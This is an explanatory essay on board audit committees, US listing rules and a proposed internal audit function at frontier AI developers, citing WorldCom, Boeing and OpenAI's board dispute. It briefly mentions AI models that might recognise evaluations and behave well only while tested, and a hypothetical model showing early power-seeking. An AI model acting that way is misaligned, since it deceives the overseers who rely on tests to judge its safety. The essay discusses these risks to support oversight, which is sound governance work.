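# Board audit committees and internal audit at AI developers

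## The audit committee and internal audit in ordinary companies

An audit committee is a group of independent directors that oversees a company's financial reporting, its external auditor and usually its internal audit. A director is independent if they have none of the ties to the company or its management that the applicable rule forbids. The external auditor is an outside firm that examines the company, most often its financial statements. Internal audit is a function within the company, separate from its management, that evaluates risk management, controls and governance for the board.

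Audit committees and internal audit are common in large listed companies. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed internal audit for frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The 2024 revision of his *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) has the function report to the board, "typically its audit committee". How much that would achieve depends on what the arrangement does in ordinary companies and on how much of it the law requires there, which is less than one might expect.

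### The directors' information problem

A board of directors has final responsibility for a company, but most of its members do not work there. They have other jobs or are retired, and they meet a handful of times a year. Surveys from around 2007 found that audit committee members spent 50 to 150 hours a year on committee work, or roughly one to four working weeks. In that time they have to oversee risks that thousands of employees create and manage.

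Directors learn nearly everything they know about the company's risks from the executives whose work they have to judge. The directors can be misinformed even if nobody lies. An executive may leave out a near miss because it ended well, or may never have heard of it because each layer of managers softened the news a little before passing it up. A director who reads only the resulting summary can't easily tell whether the company is well run or the summary just makes it look that way.

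Boards usually use internal audit as an independent check on what management reports to them. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, wrote in its 2020 guidance that the board receives reports from management, and that both rely on internal audit for independent and objective assurance. Assurance here means an evidence-based statement to the board on whether risk management works.

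Outside corporate governance, people often use "internal audit" to mean any check that a company's own staff carry out. Schuett sets this looser use aside. In the narrow sense, internal audit is a specific function that evaluates risk management for the board and is outside the chain of command it examines. A team of engineers who test their own company's product for defects is therefore not internal audit, however good the tests are. The chief audit executive runs the function. Internal auditors typically hold a professional certificate, though this is not required.

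The IIA's Three Lines Model is the standard account of who does what in managing and checking risk. At a drug manufacturer, for example, the first line is the plant managers who produce the pills. They also manage the risk of contamination, since they run the machines and can stop them. The second line is a quality department that writes the cleaning procedures, monitors the test results and challenges the plant managers when the results look bad. The third line is internal audit, which neither makes pills nor writes procedures. Its auditors might check a sample of batches to see whether the tests took place and whether anyone acted on the failures, then tell the board how well the plant managers and the quality department are doing their jobs.

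The IIA reissued the model on July 8, 2026, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that its core structure is unchanged. Internal auditors may give advice as well as assurance, provided they take no management decisions, because they would later have to audit any decision they helped to make. A chief audit executive who also runs a second-line department such as compliance faces the same problem. The IIA permits this dual role, but its *Statements of Position* call for safeguards. An obvious one is to have somebody else audit that department. According to Schuett, most listed companies have adopted the model, and it is especially popular in finance. This shows little more than that the model is workable, and Schuett also cites critics of it.

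Internal auditors are employees, so their separation from management is a matter of degree. Companies therefore split the auditors' reporting line in two. Functional reporting covers their mandate, plan and findings, and the appointment and pay of their head. Administrative reporting covers day-to-day matters such as leave, office space and expenses.

Suppose the drug manufacturer needs a new chief audit executive. The audit committee interviews the candidates, picks one, sets her salary and approves her plan for the year, and only the committee can dismiss her. The chief executive provides her team's office space and approves her travel expenses. She therefore reports functionally to the committee and administratively to the chief executive. If the chief financial officer could dismiss her or cut her bonus instead, she would be auditing her own boss whenever she audited the finance department.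 Mims makes the general point that functional reporting to the board lets internal audit raise issues without undue influence.

### From custom to statute

Audit committees are much older than the law that now governs them. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) endorsed them in 1939. In 1972 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, recommended that public companies set up audit committees of outside directors. From 1978 the NYSE required its listed companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors. In September 1999 the exchange proposed revising its requirements again, and the SEC published the proposal in the notice *Amending Audit Committee Requirements of Listed Companies*.

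Enron and WorldCom both had audit committees when their accounting scandals broke. Enron, an energy trading company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debt in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. WorldCom, a telephone company, had booked billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, a fraud that its own internal auditors uncovered in 2002. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which kept the audit committee's basic design but gave it more power and stricter membership rules.

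### What federal law requires of the committee

Section 301 of the Act required the SEC to bar the stock exchanges from listing any company whose audit committee does not meet certain standards. The SEC did so in April 2003 with Rule 10A-3, which it adopted in the release *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. The penalty is delisting, after the company has had a chance to fix the problem. The rule does not apply to companies with no listed securities.

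The current text is in the eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It contains five requirements:

- Every member must be an independent director. Apart from directors' fees, members may not take any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, and they may not be "affiliated" with it, which means controlling it, being under its control, or sharing a controller with it. Fees to a member's spouse count, and so do fees to a law firm or bank in which the member is a partner.
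- The committee must be "directly responsible" for appointing, paying and overseeing the external auditor, and for settling disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. The auditor must report directly to the committee.
- The committee must have a procedure for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing, including a confidential and anonymous route for employees.
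- It must have the authority to hire its own lawyers and other advisers.
- The company must pay for the external auditor, those advisers and the committee's ordinary expenses, in amounts that the committee decides.

If executives choose and pay the firm that checks their accounts, the firm has a reason to please them. Together, the second and fifth requirements move both decisions to directors who don't prepare the accounts.

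Rule 10A-3 defines independence mostly in terms of money and control, so an old friend of the chief executive can qualify. The exchanges add their own tests. On the NYSE, directors are not independent if they personally worked on the company's audit in the past three years as a partner or employee of its internal or outside auditor, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's handbook for public companies.

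Section 407 of the Act requires a company to disclose whether its audit committee includes at least one "financial expert" and, if it has none, to explain why. It does not require the company to have one. Expertise here means knowledge of accounting principles, financial statements, internal accounting controls and the work of an audit committee.

All of this concerns financial reporting, not product safety. Federal law, through Rule 10A-3, guarantees employees a way to bring accounting complaints to the committee, such as a bookkeeper's suspicion that invoices are false. The guarantee doesn't cover an engineer's concern that the company's product could kill someone, unless the danger also makes the accounts wrong, for example because the company has failed to record a liability. Many companies choose to let their hotlines take complaints of every kind.

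A second gap matters more for Schuett's proposal. Rule 10A-3 never uses the phrase "internal audit". It gives the committee control over the outside audit firm but not over the company's own auditors.

### The NYSE and Nasdaq rules

The two main US exchanges both apply Rule 10A-3, and their rules on the committee itself are close. They part ways over internal audit.

| | NYSE (Section 303A) | Nasdaq (5600 series) |
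| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of committee | At least three members, all independent | At least three members, all independent |
| Financial knowledge | All members financially literate, one with accounting or financial management expertise | All members able to read financial statements, one with a background in finance or accounting |
| Internal audit function | Required | Not required |
| Discussion of risk policies | Required | No such rule |
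| Companies with a controlling shareholder | Committee and internal audit still required | Committee still required |

Section 303A.07(c) of the NYSE's manual requires the internal audit function to give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management processes and system of internal controls. That wording is broader than anything in the statute because it isn't confined to financial risks. It would allow an audit of how a drug company handles contamination or how an airline handles maintenance, but it doesn't require either. The company can outsource the function to any provider other than its external auditor.

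Nasdaq has no equivalent requirement, although the law firm Davis Polk noted in 2013 that the exchange had earlier proposed one. The IIA, whose members would gain a good deal of work from the change, argues in *Promoting Good Governance and Investor Protections in Public Companies* that every company on a US exchange should follow the NYSE model.

The NYSE also requires the audit committee to discuss the company's policies on risk assessment and risk management, which is a fairly light duty. Under the exchange's commentary, the chief executive and senior managers are responsible for assessing and managing risk, and the committee should discuss major financial exposures in particular. Another part of the board can take the lead on risk, as long as the audit committee still reviews that process in general terms. A board can therefore comply whether it assigns safety to a separate committee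 or hardly discusses it at all.

Companies that have just gone public get time to build the committee. Under the eCFR text of Rule 10A-3, one member must be independent from the start, a majority after 90 days and all members after a year. The NYSE's *Text of the Proposed Rule Changes* sets a similar schedule for the committee's size, requiring one member at listing, two within 90 days and three within a year.

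A company going public on the NYSE once needed an internal audit function on the day of listing. In August 2013 the SEC (2013) approved a transition period of one year, and in the summer of 2026 the exchange proposed five years. Dunshee (2026), in *IPOs*, quotes the exchange as arguing that new public companies are already busy upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff, and that they will build a better function later, once their directors have had time to learn the business. The exchange also pointed out that Nasdaq requires no internal audit function, and argued that other protections would cover the gap, especially the assessments of financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley.

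Some of this is persuasive, since a rushed internal audit team that exists to satisfy a listing rule may not find much. The argument based on other protections is weaker. The exchange said that its internal audit rule was older than Sarbanes-Oxley and so now only supplements it, but the dates fit this account poorly. According to FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards*, the package containing the rule began in June 2002 and was still awaiting SEC approval in October 2003, more than a year after the Act.

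Another SEC proposal of 2026 would narrow the requirement that an external auditor attest to a company's financial controls. The SEC estimates that about 60% of the companies now subject to the requirement would be exempt, a figure the Center for Audit Quality cites in opposing the exemptions. Newly public companies would stay out of the largest size category for five years. If both proposals were adopted, a company could spend its first five years on the NYSE with no internal audit and no outside attestation of its controls, though its managers would still have to assess and certify them.

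CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline* examined more than 100 comment letters to the SEC and found mostly opposition or concern. Internal auditors wrote many of the letters, so the count reflects the profession's views more than investors' views. The SEC had 45 days from publication in the Federal Register to act on the proposal, or up to 90 with an extension, according to Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026). The outcome was unclear as of early December 2026.

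When a controlling shareholder, whether a person, group or company, holds more than half of the votes for directors, both exchanges excuse the controlled company from having a majority of independent directors and from the usual rules on independent pay and nominating committees. Neither exchange excuses it from having an audit committee, and Rule 10A-3 has no general exemption for such companies. Controlling shareholders and their executives can't sit on the committee, because they count as affiliates of the company. But controlling shareholders can elect the board that picks the committee, so its members may pass every independence test in the rule and still owe their seats to the shareholder whose company they oversee.

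### Who stands behind the reporting line

Federal law protects only the external auditor's reporting line to the audit committee. The NYSE requires listed companies to have an internal audit function that gives the committee its assessments, and the committee must periodically meet the internal auditors separately from management. Nasdaq companies have no such obligations. Bank supervisors add stricter rules for banks.

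In the example of the drug manufacturer, the most important rules are those on who appoints the chief audit executive and who can dismiss her. These rules come from the profession, not from the statute or the listing rules. The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards give both decisions to the board, which may act through its audit committee. The IIA issued the Standards on January 9, 2024, and they took effect a year later (IIA, 2026). The IIA counts more than 220,000 certified internal auditors in 170 countries and can discipline them, but it has no power over a company that ignores the Standards or hires a chief audit executive without a certificate.

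In a letter to the SEC, the IIA asked for a rule under which the chief audit executive "reports directly to the independent directors", but conceded that the SEC might struggle to win support for one. The SEC has made no such rule, and a company can meet every NYSE requirement on internal audit while still letting its chief financial officer dismiss the chief audit executive.

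## Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, addressed companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He had OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in mind, and he cared more about harm to large numbers of people than about the companies' own losses. Much of the preprint is a practical guide to writing the auditors' mandate, choosing whom to hire and running an audit from planning to report.

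Schuett's 2024 article in the journal *Risk Analysis* leaves out most of the manual. Instead, he explains why frontier AI is hard to govern (for example, models can acquire dangerous abilities that nobody predicted) and how internal audit should fit in with outside testers. He also cuts the list of benefits from four to three. The fourth was reputation, since the first developer with an internal audit function would look more responsible than its rivals, and he now mentions it only in a closing remark.

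Schuett says little about the audit committee in either version. In the preprint, the chief audit executive reports to the board, "ideally" to its audit committee. In the article, "ideally" is changed to "typically". Schuett never explains why the directors who oversee the accounts are the right people to read a report on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. His argument would work just as well if the auditors reported to another group of independent directors.

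### The argument in five premises

Schuett doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs these five:

1. The board depends on executives for what it knows about risk.
2. The people who build and release models have reasons to judge their own safeguards adequate.
3. Auditors outside management can find out when that judgement is wrong.
4. There are standards against which the auditors can compare what the company does.
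5. The board will act on what the auditors tell it.

Directors of AI developers depend on executives, as other part-time directors do. The claim about biased judgement is also plausible, since a head of research whose career would gain from a release may play down its risks. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. In 2024 the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause is extremely expensive, so the staff who assess the safeguards are under pressure to approve them.

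The doubtful parts are whether auditors could detect the problem, what they would measure it against, and whether directors would do anything about it.

### What the auditors could find

Schuett's main example is model evaluations, the tests that developers run to learn what a model can do, including whether it could assist with a cyberattack. He gives four reasons why the results may mislead and suggests what auditors could do about each:

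- The developer may never test for some ability. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and ask industry bodies what other developers test for.
- Results from the laboratory may not carry over to the real world. Auditors could try to predict later results from early ones, which would help managers judge how far to trust them.
- The people who run the tests have often built the model. Auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient readings.
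- The tests record a model's behaviour and not the reasons for it, so a model that recognised a test might behave well only while the test lasted. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for such deception themselves.

The tasks become harder further down the list. Most competent auditors could examine how a company chooses its tests, but testing for deception is a research problem. Doing that testing would also make the auditors something like a second safety team, and somebody else would then have to audit their tests.

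The auditors could also hire a red team, outsiders who would attack the company's systems to find security weaknesses. They could attend meetings, interview engineers and read documents to learn whether staff follow the safety framework or only tick its boxes. In the preprint, Schuett also suggests a more aggressive test, asking an engineer to break a policy to see whether anyone notices. All of this assumes that the auditors stay independent, and Schuett warns that executives often find informal ways to influence them.

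### What the board knew at OpenAI

The second benefit is a better-informed board. Under Schuett's proposal, a chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells them how reliable that assessment is. Schuett cites OpenAI as a cautionary example, where the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him later left.

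Schuett concedes that it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed. Testimony from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI allows a somewhat better guess. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said in a sworn deposition that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal safety board. She also said she did not think he had been telling the truth, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Musk runs a competing AI company, and his lawyers used testimony from Murati and Toner to attack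 Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

If Murati's account is right, internal auditors could have settled the matter quickly by asking the lawyers whether they had given the clearance and checking the safety board's records. The ChatGPT launch supports the case for internal audit less well, because telling directors about a major product is the chief executive's job. Fortune (2024) reports that Toner also said Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board. Auditors of risk management don't normally investigate such conduct.

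The episode is more awkward for the premise that the board will act. OpenAI's directors did act, without internal auditors to help them, but they could not make their decision to fire Altman last. According to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (2026) that draws on Karen Hao's book about the company, Murati, who had complained to the board about Altman's management, was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return. Ilya Sutskever, the director who had told Altman he was fired, signed it too. A dated audit finding would have been easier to defend to employees than a general loss of trust, but it might not have been enough to change their minds.

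### A contact for whistleblowers

The third benefit is that employees who see something wrong could report it to internal audit. Schuett imagines an engineer who is convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the internal auditors, who don't answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditors work inside the company, the engineer would not have to disclose secrets to outsiders. Schuett admits that this isn't a typical role for internal audit.

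A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 suggests both the appeal and the limits of internal audit. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed, wrote to its safety oversight bodies that the way it had communicated about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI defended the dismissals and alleged a "breach of trust", according to CBS News (*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Internal auditors could have given worried colleagues somewhere to go, but they have no power to stop a dismissal, so employees who expect to lose their jobs for speaking up would also need other protection.

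### What experts thought in 2023

The idea had support in the field from the start. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what AGI developers should do, and 51 replied in April and May 2023. One statement was that developers should have an internal audit team that assesses whether their risk management works, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. It didn't mention an audit committee.

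Of the 51 respondents, 26 strongly agreed and 18 somewhat agreed, for a total of 86.3% in agreement. Four neither agreed nor disagreed, and three disagreed. The mean response was 1.29 on a scale from -2 to 2.

Internal audit received less support than most of the other statements, ranking 36th out of 50 by mean score. Average agreement across all statements was 85.2%. Audits of models by outside parties had a mean score of 1.80. Staff of AI companies gave internal audit a lower mean score (1.12) than academics did (1.73), though the groups were small and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

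Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves, and they suspect that the abstract wording of the statements raised agreement. Respondents spent a median of 11 minutes on the entire survey. The result shows people who worked on AI safety and governance liked the idea, but it is very weak evidence that the idea would work.

In the preprint, Schuett acknowledges that he lacks better evidence. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud, but he notes that these outcomes don't match the benefits he claims and that the findings might not apply to AI companies. He calls his case "somewhat speculative". In the 2024 article, he no longer lists this among the limitations, but he still calls for empirical research.

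### Auditing without a settled standard

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with an accounting standard, but Schuett concedes that internal audit methods for frontier AI "do not yet exist". Such methods are hard to create because the field has no agreed best practices and any method might soon go out of date. He suggests adapting the practices of information technology audits, but most of those he lists concern how to run an audit team well (enough time, support from managers, a clear scope) rather than how safe a model has to be.

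How much the lack of agreed standards matters depends on what the directors want to know. An auditor can answer yes or no when they ask whether the company ran the tests that its safety framework requires, because the framework itself is the standard. But there is no agreed standard for judging whether those tests would reveal a model that can help make a biological weapon, so the auditor can offer only an expert opinion on that.

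So the premise about standards holds for auditing whether a company follows its rules, but mostly fails for auditing whether those rules are good enough. A company can write lenient rules and then pass every audit of whether it follows them. Directors who read a clean report could then be more confident than they should be.

### Delay, skills and the design of the function

Schuett expects executives and researchers to find auditors annoying, and he accepts that audits could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released its model GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks it plausible that auditors would still have found flaws in the risk assessment, which could have taken weeks or months more to fix. He argues that such a delay would be good for society and perhaps for the company too, and gives the example of Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot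 Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak, because internal audit checks risk management and might well have missed a few wrong answers in a demonstration.

The shortage of skills may be harder to fix. Few people know both frontier AI and internal audit, so developers would have to train auditors in AI, AI experts in auditing, or both. In the preprint, Schuett suggests starting with a chief audit executive and two full-time staff, and growing to between three and five staff over two years.

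Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, take up these practical problems. They wrote the study at Arcadia Impact, an organisation in London, and its first question is what to audit. They compare three levels:

| Level of audit | What the auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
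| Model | What the model can do and whether its safeguards hold | Fast | High | High |
| System | Security, access controls, monitoring and response to incidents | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides on releases, and whether the company follows its own commitments | Slowly | Low | Low |

This partly answers both objections. Governance audits rely on interviews and documents, need little AI expertise and mostly don't disrupt engineers' work. System audits can use skills and methods from ordinary information technology audits. But governance audits reveal the least about how dangerous a model is. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known software flaws unpatched until attackers used them.

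A developer can staff internal audit with employees, an outside firm or a mixture. Employees know the company and can work within its security rules, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about the company and would need to receive sensitive data. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in specialists. This helps with the skills problem, though the specialists may see little of the evidence. When METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and less on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence.

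Timing is also a problem because high-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, while Gomez and colleagues put major model releases at roughly one every 110 days. About three releases would therefore fall between annual audits. An unscheduled review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the gap between two releases. More frequent audits would keep the findings current, but they would take more time from the safety staff whose work the auditors want to check. Automated checks of records such as access logs could reduce that burden, though they would require new software that itself needs oversight.

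Under professional standards, internal auditors should have access to everything they need. At an AI developer, that could include the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. Gomez and colleagues propose giving most auditors only policies and ordinary records. A few technical specialists would examine the most sensitive material on computers with no outside connection and no means of copying data. OpenAI set a partial precedent when it gave Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, access to the hidden reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. If a company refuses any technical access, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

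Gomez and colleagues reason from auditing standards and practice in other industries, and the ratings in the table are their judgements. They didn't measure how long an audit delayed a release or how many faults it found. Still, they make a good case that developers can reduce the problems of delay and scarce skills, mainly by auditing governance and systems first. Testing the models would still be slow and expensive, and would still require scarce experts.

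### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires 12 tests before each model release. Two internal auditors have three weeks to find out whether the company ran all 12 on the model it released in March.

The auditors list the tests in the framework and ask for a dated result for each, the model version tested and the name of the person who signed it off. Nine tests have all of these. The other three have nothing on file. Missing paperwork doesn't prove that nobody ran the tests, so the auditors search the computing logs and interview the evaluation team. The logs show no runs. Two evaluators explain that the release was moved a week earlier and that their manager told them to skip the three slowest tests. The chief executive approved the release based on a memo that said testing was complete.

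The auditors write up the finding, rate it as high risk and explain that the public may be using a model with dangerous abilities that nobody looked for. They recommend that the company run the three tests immediately and change its release software to block the release of any model without 12 results on file.

The head of research accepts the facts but disputes the rating. She says that an earlier version passed the three tests in January and that the model changed little afterwards. She promises new results within ten working days. She rejects the software lock because it would hold up urgent fixes.

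The auditors can check some of this. The January results exist, but the framework makes no exception for small changes, so the company still broke its own rule. Neither auditor can answer the technical question of whether the January results hold for the March model, so they say this in the report and suggest an outside specialist. The chief audit executive sends the directors the report with management's response and points out that the memo was false.

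The directors have several options, and they can combine them:

- They can accept the ten-day plan. This costs almost nothing, but the model stays in use while nobody knows the results.
- They can order the company to restrict or withdraw the model until the results arrive. This is the safest choice if the missing tests concern severe dangers, and it will cost the company revenue and customers.
- They can insist on the software lock, with an emergency procedure for urgent fixes. This makes a repeat less likely but does nothing about the model already released.
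- They can change the framework so that results from an earlier version count. The next release would then comply more easily without being any safer.

Before choosing, the directors need to ask which three of the 12 tests the team skipped, because they could be minor checks or every test for biological weapons. Even if good results arrived ten days later, the company would have released a model without knowing them, and the directors would still need to find out who wrote the memo and why. The auditors would return after the next release to check whether all 12 results were on file.

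## Whether an audit committee can do this job

Internal auditors at an AI developer who report to the audit committee may still depend on management and soften their reports. Even if they report honestly that a model is dangerous, the committee may not understand the report. The reporting line addresses only the first problem, and the evidence that it works for that is mixed.

### WorldCom's auditors and their committee

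WorldCom is the best-known case of internal auditors bypassing executives and going to an audit committee. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) give the fullest account in *Report of Investigation*. They joined WorldCom's board only after the fraud became public, and they could not interview the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, or the controller, David Myers.

Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, reported partly to Sullivan. Management decided who held her job and could dismiss her, while the audit committee only reviewed and agreed with the decision. Someone from her department attended every committee meeting, but the committee met for only three to five hours a year.

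In May 2002 Cooper's team began a follow-up audit of capital spending. On May 29 a colleague told the auditors about adjustments of roughly $800 million a quarter for "prepaid capacity", a term they had apparently never heard. The adjustments moved line costs, which WorldCom paid to carry calls and data over other companies' networks, out of expenses and into assets. This made profits look higher. Myers emailed Cooper to ask what there was to audit, since the company was spending almost nothing on capital. Sullivan asked her to wait until the third quarter. She carried on, and Gene Morse, a manager on her team, soon found the first false entry in the computerised journal. He said the entries were easy to spot because they were very large, round sums.

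Cooper and a colleague contacted the audit committee's chairman, Max Bobbitt, on about June 12, according to WorldCom's *Sworn Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1)* (2002). Five days later Myers admitted to them that he had no support for the entries. On June 20 Sullivan asked Bobbitt to hold off telling the committee for the rest of the week. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that afternoon. On June 25, about 13 days after Cooper first contacted Bobbitt, the board fired Sullivan and WorldCom announced that it would correct its accounts by $3.85 billion.

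The committee mattered once Cooper reached it. But the fraud had begun in 1999, and her department had audited capital spending in 2001 without finding the entries. The timing in 2002 also helped her. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had resigned in April, and KPMG had replaced Arthur Andersen as external auditor in May, so the new firm had no earlier opinion to defend. Beresford and colleagues concluded that the structure of internal audit made it ineffective against wrongdoing by management. According to eWeek's *WorldCom Can Sue Former CEO Ebbers, Investment Bankers*, the bankruptcy examiner found that the committee had "barely scratched beneath the surface" of the accounting issues it reviewed, but he recommended no claims against it or internal audit.

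At the June 20 meeting, Sullivan argued that the costs should be recorded as assets because they would produce revenue later. Some of the non-accountants found this reasonable, and some thought that KPMG didn't understand the industry well enough. The KPMG partner, Farrell Malone, was able to reply that accounting rules did not allow this and that Sullivan had no documents to support it. If a head of research explained to an AI developer's audit committee why a skipped safety test didn't matter, the committee would have no equally settled rules to rely on, and might have nobody like Malone in the room.

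### Studies of whom auditors serve

Cooper's team was unusually persistent, so its behavior may not be typical of internal auditors. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, with added survey questions. The experiment compared how auditors rated the risk of fraud when reporting to the audit committee and when reporting to management.

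The auditors reported lower risk ratings to the committee than to management, although one would expect them to be franker with the committee. They felt more personally threatened by telling the committee that risk was high. Norman and colleagues conclude that the committee can itself threaten auditors' independence. The reason may be that a manager who receives a high rating can fix the problem quietly, whereas sending the same rating to the committee embarrasses executives with whom the auditor still has to work.

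The experiment suggests that changing the reporting line is not enough if executives can punish the auditor in other ways. It doesn't show that auditors should report to management instead. An executive can keep a frank report from the directors, so a slightly softened one that reaches them may still be more useful.

In *Internal audit quality and financial reporting quality*, Abbott and colleagues (2016) surveyed chief internal auditors at large US firms and compared the answers with the quality of the firms' financial reporting. They found that internal audit needed both independence and competence to monitor the accounts effectively. This is a correlation, and companies that take internal audit seriously may take their accounts seriously for other reasons. Still, it suggests that an AI developer that starts with independent auditors who know nothing about AI would get less than half the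 benefit of having auditors with both qualities.

*Internal auditors' roles: From watchdogs to helpers and protectors of the top manager* (Roussy, 2013) is based on interviews with internal auditors in Quebec's public sector. The auditors had audit committees, but in practice they mostly served the head of the organisation. Interviews in one province's public administration can't establish how common this is in companies. But they describe a kind of dependence that wouldn't appear on an organisation chart, in which auditors see protecting the top manager as their job and don't need to be threatened into it.

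None of these studies concerned AI or product safety. The findings about people probably apply best to AI developers, because auditors there would also worry about their careers and want colleagues to like them. The findings about accounts apply less well. Abbott and colleagues could compare internal audit with the quality of financial reports, but nobody has an equally good measure of a model's safety.

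The pressure on auditors would probably be at least as strong as in financial auditing, but this is a guess. A finding that a test was weak may feel less risky to report than a finding of fraud, because it usually doesn't accuse anyone of a crime. But a safety finding could delay a release that the whole company has been working towards. An auditor could also soften a rating of AI risk without anyone noticing, since there is no agreed scale.

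### Can outsiders correct for capture?

Schuett accepts that senior management can capture internal audit and describes independence as an ongoing challenge for every internal audit function. He replies that companies also need outside assurance. For AI developers, he has in mind external auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards.

Comparing internal audit's reports with those of outside reviewers would help in some cases. If the internal auditors report that testing is complete and an outside reviewer can't find three of the results, the directors learn that one of them is wrong. But the comparison only works if the outsiders don't depend on the same executives as the internal auditors. Federal law gives a listed company's audit committee control over the firm that audits the accounts, but it has no matching rule for a firm that tests AI models. A head of research who chooses the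 testers, negotiates their contract and decides what they may see could influence both the testers and the internal auditors. The directors would therefore have to choose the outsiders themselves, or at least approve the terms.

More sources also mean more reports to read. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", where directors receive many uncoordinated reports and still miss gaps between them. He wants reviewers to use the same terms and risk thresholds, share information and combine their reports where appropriate. Shared terms seem useful, but combined reports are riskier because the reviewers might settle a disagreement among themselves that the directors needed to hear about.

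### Boeing's committee and the duty of oversight

An audit committee may never ask about the most serious danger, even if its auditors are fully independent. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and shareholders sued Boeing's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed.

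The claim concerned the duty of oversight. In Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs the board of the company's central risks, and they must not ignore the warnings it produces. Lawyers call suits over this duty Caremark claims, after a 1996 case. They are hard to win because shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor judgement. In 2019, however, the Delaware Supreme Court had let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people.

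Boeing's audit committee was the board's main body for overseeing risk. According to Zurn's opinion, it dealt mostly with financial risks and legal compliance and did not regularly discuss aircraft safety. No other committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The full board had no regular schedule for discussing it and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers saw warning signs that never reached the directors.

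Boeing's aircraft had to meet Federal Aviation Administration requirements, but Zurn did not accept this as a substitute for the board's own monitoring. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that passes every outside test the law requires but whose directors never discuss the results.

Zurn had to accept the shareholders' well-pleaded allegations at that stage, and the case never went to trial. The directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, as JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports. Their insurers paid, so the settlement is less of a deterrent than its size suggests. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. It had already set up a board committee on aerospace safety after the second crash.

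The ruling doesn't require every company with a dangerous product to have a separate safety committee. The directors would have had a much better defence if an audit committee had put aircraft safety on its agenda every quarter and demanded regular reports. But giving a committee general responsibility for "risk" does little if the committee takes that to mean only financial risk.

The duty of oversight covers more AI developers than the rules on audit committees do, because it also applies to companies with no listed shares, such as Blue Bell. A court would still have to decide whether model safety is a central risk in the relevant sense, but that should not be difficult if the developer warns that its models could help cause mass deaths. The standard is low, though. Directors only have to try to stay informed, and a board can try sincerely and still fail to understand what it hears.

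### How ready committee members feel

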